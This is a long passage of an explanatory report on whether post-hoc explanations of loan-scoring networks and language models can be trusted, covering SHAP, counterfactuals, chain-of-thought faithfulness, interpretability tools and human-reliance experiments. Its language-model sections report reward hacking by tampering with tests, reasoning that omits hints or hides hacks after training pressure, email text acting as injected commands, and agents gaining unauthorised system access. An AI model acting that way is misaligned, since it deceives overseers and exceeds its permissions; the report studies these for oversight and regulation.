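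The theorem further assumes that the fact in question can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference population lies outside the range of interest. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine whatever behaviour is under discussion inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

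Now take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as risk rising with debt and risk falling with debt. Someone tries to tell which is true from the attribution alone. Whatever rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here each term is a guarantee that must hold for every model in the family. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise falling risk at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for recognising rising risk can be no higher than 20%, which is no better than guessing with a coin weighted to land on "falling" 80% of the time.

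A model with debt as its only input shows why. For this model, SHAP's credit for debt is the applicant's risk minus the average risk in the reference population. Suppose our applicant's debt is 45% of income, two networks both put the applicant's risk at 0.31, and nobody in the reference population has a debt between 40% and 50% of income. The networks agree everywhere outside that band, with an average risk of 0.10, so both give debt a credit of 0.21. Inside the band, one network's risk rises as debt passes 45% and the other's falls. Paying off a little debt would therefore help the applicant under one network and hurt under the other, even though the credit is identical. The full proof does not need an empty band, because one can change the model elsewhere to restore the average.

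This is a worst-case result, and lenders don't choose networks to make SHAP fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of them tabular, and checked the attributions against how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and there was no way to know in advance when they would.

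Running the model on slightly changed inputs did work. By one calculation, if a model's output cannot change too fast as its inputs change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten features affect the output, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of catching a real effect. On the loan network that means 48 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so the method is practical for a specific question but not for testing all 400 inputs at once.

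### How much one explanation can tell anyone

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a weaker requirement than Bilodeau and colleagues do, but its results are still mostly negative. The November 2026 version calls an explanation informative if it rules out some previously possible pattern of predictions on other cases. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

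Ordinary counterfactuals fail too. If our applicant knows only that the network would approve at 38% debt, they can't rule out a refusal at 37%. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one is informative, because every smaller change must then lead to refusal, but practical software usually can't guarantee this.

The definition is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. A loan officer who has seen a thousand sensible explanations may reasonably expect the next one to be sensible, but the authors leave this kind of probable reasoning for later work. Still, a legal reason for refusing someone credit should rest on more than such an expectation.

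The positive results are more useful to a lender. SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals become informative for trees of limited depth. A counterfactual also becomes informative for any model with a limit on how fast its score can change, provided the recipient is told both the limit and the score. Suppose the lender can prove that the network's risk never changes by more than 0.01 per percentage point of debt, and that at 38% debt the risk is 0.247. The cut-off is 0.25, so approval is certain only within 0.3 points of 38%. If the lender instead suggests 36%, where the risk is 0.229, approval is certain from about 34% to 38%, so the applicant doesn't have to hit an exact figure. Proving such a limit for a real network with 400 inputs may be difficult.

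### When the explainer has something to hide

Engineers who use LIME to find a bug want an accurate explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Bordt and colleagues call the first kind of setting cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that explanation methods are unsuitable for adversarial settings, which is where the law usually demands explanations.

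Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations, but a provider can also shape them without lying. It chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and can defend many combinations as reasonable. The choice of model alone makes a large difference. On the German credit data, for a typical person whom both models treated the same way, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. A bank could try a few combinations and keep the one whose reasons cause it the least trouble.

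Even to check that a bank's explanations match its model, an examiner needs to be able to run the model. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups.

This seems right for regulators. It is less helpful for refused applicants, who can't run the network and will get either the bank's explanation or none. They would be better off if a regulator fixed the method, settings and reference population before the bank saw any results, although the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues also concede that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, but they care that the examiner designs and runs the tests. They therefore object mainly to letting the interested party do the explaining.

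### Rudin's objection, and what survives it

Rudin makes the more basic objection that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any of them. She would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

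The methods' inventors accept much of this criticism. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues grant that an explanation often can't be completely faithful without describing the whole model, so they aim for one that is faithful for inputs close to the one being explained.

That reply doesn't solve the problem, because a copy can also be wrong near the case being explained. A better reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be a copy. The statement "At 38% debt the network would have approved you" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it isn't an approximation. It is either true or false, and running the network once with that debt figure shows which. Wachter and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe counterfactuals as showing how a decision depends on external facts, without conveying the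 model's internal logic.

Rudin's argument is a strong objection to using a simplified copy in place of the network, but a weak one to narrow statements that somebody has checked. A statement that narrow can help an applicant get approved next time, but it can't show a supervisor that the network is sound.

### Checks an assessor can run

The assessor needs the frozen version of the model that made the decisions, the explanation software with its settings, and the reference data.

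An explanation method can be tested on a model whose correct explanation is known. The tester copies the training data, replaces the outcomes with ones produced by a simple rule, such as default whenever debt exceeds 40% of income, and adds a column of random numbers. After training the same type of model on this data and confirming that it has learned the rule, the tester runs the explanation software, which should rank debt highest and give the random column almost no importance. A method that fails should not be used to explain loan decisions, but a pass is weaker evidence, because the real network is more complicated than the planted rule. Another useful test is to explain a model trained on shuffled outcomes. Bordt and colleagues did this with breast-cancer data and found SHAP explanations that were hard to distinguish from those of a model with 96% accuracy.

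One way to test an explanation is to replace the facts it cites with values from other applicants and see whether the score moves more than it does when the same number of uncited facts are replaced. This catches explanations that have little to do with the model. It can't settle which reference population is right, because each explanation in the SHAP example passes the test on its own population. With values from the original population, replacing debt lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.20 and replacing income lowers it only to 0.30, so debt appears to matter more. With the mortgage customers' values, replacing debt lowers it to 0.40 and replacing income lowers it to 0.20, so income appears to matter more.

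The first test of an explanation is to repeat it for the identical application with a different random seed each time. If debt is the main reason in 55 runs out of 100, the letter shouldn't call it the main reason. Taking more samples will usually reduce this kind of noise. The second test is to change the income from 28,000 to 28,010, check that the score has hardly moved, and see whether the reasons have changed.

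Comparing several explanation methods can reveal disagreement, which is a reason to investigate further and check whether the methods measure different things. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, which a lender could use to produce agreement deliberately.

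The easiest check on a suggested change, and the hardest to dispute, is to run the altered application through the model and see whether it is approved. The assessor should then test the change as the applicant would actually make it. Our applicant would have to pay off 1,960 to get from 45% to 38%. If the money comes from savings, and savings are among the 400 inputs, the network might still reject the application. The assessor should also try 37% and 36%, because few people will hit the target exactly.

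If a language model writes the letter, the wording also needs checking. Geng and colleagues tested three language models, all now superseded, on 39,239 consumer loans. When given a ranking of reasons from SHAP, the models nearly always kept the right ones at the top. Rankings the models produced on their own generally had little in common with SHAP's. A lender can reasonably let a language model phrase the reasons, but should get the reasons from tests on the network.

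### When this route is good enough

For finding bugs, the standard can be low. An engineer who follows a false lead loses an afternoon, and Günther and colleagues accept the methods as useful heuristics for this kind of work. For a decision about a person, an assessor could accept a post-hoc explanation if all of these hold:

- The explanation is for a specific question, such as what change would have led to approval, and the letter claims no more than that.
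- Someone has confirmed the answer by running the actual model on this applicant's case. A good average over other cases is not enough.
- The lender fixed the method, settings and reference population in advance and disclosed them, and someone independent can rerun the whole thing.
- The stated reasons survive repeat runs and other reasonable choices of reference population. Where they don't, the lender reports the range of answers.
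- Any suggested change is one the person can make, and it works with some margin for error.

A counterfactual explanation for a loan applicant can meet these conditions today. A ranked list of principal reasons meets them less easily, because the top reason may differ between two defensible reference populations. If it does, the lender has to either justify its choice of population or admit that there is no single main reason. To determine whether the network discriminates, the regulator should run its own tests on the network rather than rely on the lender's explanations.

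## Explaining large language models

The methods that work for the loan network start from a fixed list of inputs and a single number to explain, and a large language model has neither. For example, the lender might drop its application form and have a language model read each applicant's letter, bank statements and emails, then write "approve" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons.

### Free text, scale and tool calls

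LIME and SHAP can treat each word as a separate feature and delete words to see how the output changes. But if an applicant's letter says "I have never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the claim instead of removing it. Scores for single words are also hard to act on, because an applicant can do nothing about "although" having counted against them. Scoring whole sentences helps a little, but someone has to decide where to divide the text. The same debt may also appear in the letter, the statements and an email, so deleting one mention may have no effect even if the debt determined the decision.

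The 20,000 test runs used on the loan network are feasible for a large language model too, despite its size. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 trillion multiplications to read a file of 2,000 words and word fragments, so the full set of runs would take about 80 million times as many multiplications as the 48 billion the loan network needed. A server with eight current AI chips could still finish in an hour or so, provided the model writes only a verdict. Deciding what to vary is harder, because nobody has a list of everything in free text that might affect the answer.

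The lender can still test a narrow counterfactual. It can change the debt from 45% of income to 38% wherever the figure appears, then run the altered file 100 times, because the model picks its words partly at random. If the system approves the application in 97 of those runs, the lender can report that result as one tested on the real model. However, the lender can only test the debt this way if it already suspects that the debt affected the decision.

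Agents add another difficulty, because an explanation of their last step can miss an earlier mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a goal, splits it into tasks, calls tools, reads the results and updates its plan, while people check far less often than it acts. Suppose the lender's agent looks up an applicant in a credit register and gets the file of someone else with the same name. It adds the stranger's debts to the applicant's and recommends refusal. "Debt too high" correctly explains the recommendation, but it doesn't show that the agent used the wrong person's file several steps earlier.

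The documents can also change what the agent does. Syed and colleagues point out that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their input. A sentence in an email can therefore act as a command, and a list of financial factors would not include it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the text can be part of the calculation, like the intermediate lines in a long division. This makes it a better candidate for an explanation than reasons requested after the decision.

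Language models can easily produce reasons for a decision when asked afterwards. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models the outcome of a hiring, credit, medical or legal case and asked them to justify it, then asked them to justify the opposite outcome in the same case. The models justified both outcomes in 396 of 400 pairs of prompts, and the other four failed because of technical errors. Veldanda also found that the explanations varied in length and tone with the person's name. That test is weak because it counted a difference in either direction, and almost any change to a prompt alters the wording a little.

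A model may also reach an answer through its internal calculations and then write a chain of thought that played no part in producing it. To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, researchers usually introduce an influence whose effect they can measure.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
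2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the model's answer changes from B to C and its reasoning gives three paragraphs of chemistry without mentioning the professor, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. Among answers that the hint changed, the faithfulness rate is the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

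In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known figures on how often a model's reasoning mentions the hints it used. Young reports the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with openly available weights, most of them much newer. Hints swayed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no strong relationship to model size. It also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

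| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young retested DeepSeek-R1 and measured faithfulness at 74.8%, nearly double the 2025 figure for a model of the same name. Young attributes the difference mainly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The studies therefore do not show that faithfulness rose from a quarter to two-thirds in a year.

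The measured rate depends heavily on that standard. A second way of scoring the same answers, which accepted many bare mentions of the hint, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A regulator who reads that a model is "90% faithful" should ask whether a bare mention of the hint was enough or whether the scoring required an explicit statement that the answer relied on it.

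The applicant may never see the model acknowledge what influenced its answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 swayed cases from the same experiment and found this divergence between reasoning and answer in 55.4% of them. A lender that copies the model's closing paragraph into a refusal letter is therefore using the less informative part of the text.

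Accuracy tests can't replace the hint test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Biased prompts turned right answers into wrong ones at almost the same rate, 1.3% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude, but the reasoning acknowledged the bias in 13.0% of GPT-4o's cases and 75.0% of Claude's. An assessor therefore has to test the exact model the lender uses.

### Cues that arrive through tools

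Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent finds most of its information in files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted clues about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, in either the message or the result of a tool call, using the same wording in both. Some clues stated the preference outright. Others, such as a chain of emails, required the model to infer it.

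In all 15 models they tested, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came through a tool, and less likely when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues calculate how often an influence goes unrecorded as

(share of answers that follow the clue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

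Suppose a model's answers follow the clue half the time, and its reasoning includes the decision to do so in 60% of those cases when the clue is in the message and 30% when it comes through a tool. The clue's influence would then go unrecorded in 20% of all answers when it is in the message and 35% when it comes through a tool. Some of those answers may match the clue by coincidence, although Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any clue.

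Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. When a newer language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, acted as the monitor, reading the reasoning detectably helped it only when the clue was in the user's message. This is a problem for the lender, whose agent might learn from an email that an applicant is pregnant. A regulator would most want to find this kind of influence, but it is the kind for which the reasoning is least dependable.

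### Whether the steps do any work

The hint test detects omissions but doesn't show whether the written steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chances of reaching its final answer. When models got a question wrong, they had seldom been committed to the wrong answer from the start (1% to 3% of responses for ordinary models and 12.4% for one trained to reason), so the written steps often do contribute. But when the prompt contained a cue, a small reasoning model mostly wrote steps that made no real difference.

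*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar, and only the final attribution changed. Such reasoning is a weak explanation for a refusal, because it would fit an approval equally well. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer flipped.

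Incomplete reasoning can still help to catch misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the reasoning that a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote while programming. They were looking for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Such monitoring is useful as long as incriminating sentences appear often enough to be worth looking for, but a refused applicant needs a correct explanation of one particular decision.

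### Training on the reasoning itself

If a model sometimes writes incriminating sentences in its chain of thought, its developer might be tempted to train it not to. Google estimated the possible effects of training on the chain of thought by analysing a small earlier run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. That run did not lead to a production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

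During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

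The cleaner text would have been misleading, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them unmentioned. If hacks rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the model by counting suspicious words would have reported that the problem had more than halved.

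*CoT Monitoring* found a similar result. Adding the monitor to the training reward made agents behave better at first, but with heavier optimisation they kept cheating and their reasoning no longer revealed it.

A regulator could easily create the same pressure by penalising lenders whenever a model's reasoning mentioned pregnancy or ethnic origin. A developer could comply by changing how the model decides, but it is usually easier to change what the model writes. The rule should instead penalise *use* of the forbidden factor, which an examiner can test by altering that fact in the applicant's file and rerunning the model. The examiner should also ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training makes a chain of thought that omits the factor much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

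Even without such a rule, liability gives a firm a motive to train away the embarrassing parts of its model's reasoning if it expects that reasoning to turn up in court. Courts and regulators could reduce this motive by giving credit to firms that preserve unedited reasoning and disclose what they find in it, although it's unclear how much credit would be enough.

### Less of the reasoning on the page

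Reading chains of thought may also become less useful even if no one tampers with them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design choices affect it. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

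OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks how well a model does without writing any reasoning and how far it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that predict text better rely less on written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also reduce this reliance. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

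The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, came to a similar view in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026). It concluded that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The trend isn't uniform. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A regulator who approves a system because its reasoning is readable should therefore repeat the tests for each new version.

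### Features inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from its internal activity rather than from what it writes. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Concepts tend to correspond to patterns of activity across many units, and researchers call these patterns features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for these patterns. Let x be the list of numbers at one point in the language model as it processes one word. The autoencoder computes

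f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where f holds the strengths of the features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training chooses the weights W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many features active at once. The list f can contain millions of features, but for any given word nearly all of them are zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

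The name given to a feature is a guess until someone tests it. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the feature influences the model's output as well as responding to its input.

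An attribution graph describes how a model's features interact to produce a single answer. Anthropic researchers, who introduced these graphs in 2025, replaced some of the model's internal layers with a more readable substitute built from features, then traced how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

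Researchers traced how a large language model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its output described the standard school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the way the network had done it.

### How much the tools capture

The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the internal activity they were trained to reconstruct, but that doesn't mean they explained 65% of the model's behaviour. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When they replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, performance fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features evidently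 missed something important.

The readable substitute used for Anthropic's attribution graphs produced the same next word as the original model in about half of cases. The method took the model's attention to earlier words as given and didn't explain it. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and the lender's file might run to thousands of words, with a dozen tool calls.

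Some specialists doubted that sparse autoencoders were the right tool. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and made research on them a lower priority. The simpler method, a linear probe, learns one weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that separates labelled examples. It can be good at detection, but it doesn't break the model's activity down into parts that a person can read. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts could share as few as 30% of their features, so the list of features depends partly on the tool. SHAP has the same problem when repeat runs give different main reasons.

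These figures are for models that have since been replaced, and later tools may capture more. But in December, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. OpenAI wrote in November that its monitoring had so far relied on chains of thought and on whatever it could learn from actions and internal activity.

Evidence from inside the network is still indirect, because an attribution graph describes a substitute for the original model. Rudin's objection to simplified copies therefore applies, since the explanation may be wrong where the substitute differs from the original. Intervention partly answers this objection, because researchers change the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. When swapping Texas for California produces "Sacramento", the evidence for that part of the graph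 comes from the original model as well as the substitute.

Such tests need controls. Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state no real input would produce, much as SHAP's sampling produces impossible applicants. A careful tester would use changes of ordinary size and compare them with equally large changes in random directions. Negative results are also hard to interpret. If suppressing a "pregnancy" feature doesn't change the loan decision, the model may not have used the pregnancy, or other features may carry the same information.

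A lender that rents its language model over the internet can't run any of these tests, because it has no access to the weights. It would have to ask the developer to run them, and the developer may not want to spend hours on one refused loan.

### What a regulator could accept today

An audit log is the easiest record to require and the least open to dispute. The log for the applicant with the common name, who earns 40,000 and owes 8,000, might contain the following.

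| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Application arrives | Income 40,000, debts 8,000, date of birth |
| 10:02:14 | Agent searches credit register | Search by name only; result shows debts of 31,000 and a different date of birth |
| 10:02:20 | Agent totals debts | 39,000, or 97.5% of income |
| 10:02:31 | Agent recommends refusal | Full text of recommendation |
| 10:02:35 | Loan officer confirms | Officer's name; four seconds after the recommendation |

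The log shows where the error occurred, though not why the agent searched by name only. The lender can now change the search tool to require a date of birth. The log also shows that the human approval took four seconds. Without the stranger's debts, the figure would have been 20%.

To be useful, the log has to include the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, the complete inputs, every tool call with its result, and every approval. The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent's own summary of its work is just more generated text. Keeping these records raises privacy problems, so the regulator also has to limit access to them and how long the lender stores them.

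Syed and colleagues list missing audit trails among the main governance failures of agents, because without them nobody can reconstruct what happened. Such reconstructions already matter. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) recount how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days in 2026 gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

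A regulator could also accept a monitor as a safeguard, but not as an explanation. Taylor and colleagues say it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and the monitor can block an action before it does harm. The lender should have to report how often the monitor catches problems planted by testers, including those in tool results, and how often it raises false alarms. If the monitor catches 80% of planted problems and flags nothing in our applicant's case, that is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't explain why the model refused the application.

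A regulator shouldn't accept a chain of thought or an attribution graph alone as the explanation of a single decision. The EU's highest court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and in Young's tests the reasoning omitted an influence in about three in ten cases where that influence had changed the answer. The chain of thought can still suggest factors to test. If it cites debt, the lender can restore the recorded inputs and tool results, change the debt everywhere it appears, and rerun the decision many times. The lender should do the same for facts that the reasoning never mentions but the law forbids it to use, such as pregnancy.

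The number of runs limits what the lender can claim. If changing a forbidden fact makes no difference in 100 independent runs, the true rate of changed decisions on that file could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Across 100,000 similar files, that would mean up to 3,000 changed decisions. A lender that can't accept this risk can leave the decision to the scorecard and use the language model only to extract facts from the letter.

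## Checking whether explanations help the people who use them

Suppose the lender's explanations pass every technical check, so the reasons on the loan officer's screen are the ones that moved the network's score. The officer may still misread them, skip them, or assume from their presence that somebody has already looked at the case. The assessor has to test the explanations on loan officers to find out.

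### Three kinds of test

Researchers mostly use three designs, each comparing people who get the explanation with people who get only the model's output. In a prediction test, participants look at a case and predict what the model will output. In an error-detection test, researchers count how many wrong outputs participants catch. Accepting a wrong one is called over-reliance. In a joint-decision test, participants make the final decision with the model's help, and researchers score that decision.

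The accuracy of the decisions people make with AI advice matters most in practice, but the overall score can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who got written explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who got none. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. At these rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2% if 80% of the advice were right, but by only 1.2 points if half were right. The explanations made people agree with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right, but the experiment found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

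### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups used a model based on either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone practised on ten New York apartments, learning the true price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve more.

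People who could see the two-fact model's coefficients were the best at predicting their model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the eight-fact model with hidden coefficients followed theirs, even though they would have done better, on average, by copying the predictions for ordinary apartments.

The test of error detection used an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price *less* than people who couldn't. The gap was small, about 0.19 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistic. In a repeat with 750 people and more typical US prices, it was about 0.34.

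The other two experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, showing the coefficients did no harm. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model more, and the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

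A lender with a readable scorecard could use both remedies by asking officers for their own view first and flagging unusual applications. The participants were members of the public who used an unfamiliar model for a few minutes, so officers who use the same scorecard every day may do better.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with AI predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the participants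 also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, because low bone density is a sign of age. The heatmaps therefore correctly showed that the model was relying on something outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

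The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. They are very unlikely to have recovered all of it, as a regulator would need them to if it relied on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave each person eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model had answered four of the problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The figures for wrong answers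 below are derived from the paper's other results.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so the reasoning may have been informative. With about 200 judgements per group, though, most of these differences could be due to chance. The two-sided version is the most promising, because it lowered acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of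 right ones. A lender could easily try it by also showing the officer the case against refusal.

Other recent experiments are mostly discouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in over-reliance between the types of explanation it compared. Participants also reported using the explanations less when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%), although they needed them more when it was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction ended up more accurate than the AI. That share was lower among people who got explanations designed to persuade.

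### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments on classification tasks. People given an AI prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person given both would outperform one given only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

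Even this may overstate the benefit. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the experiments with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important factors, gave a counterfactual or showed similar cases.

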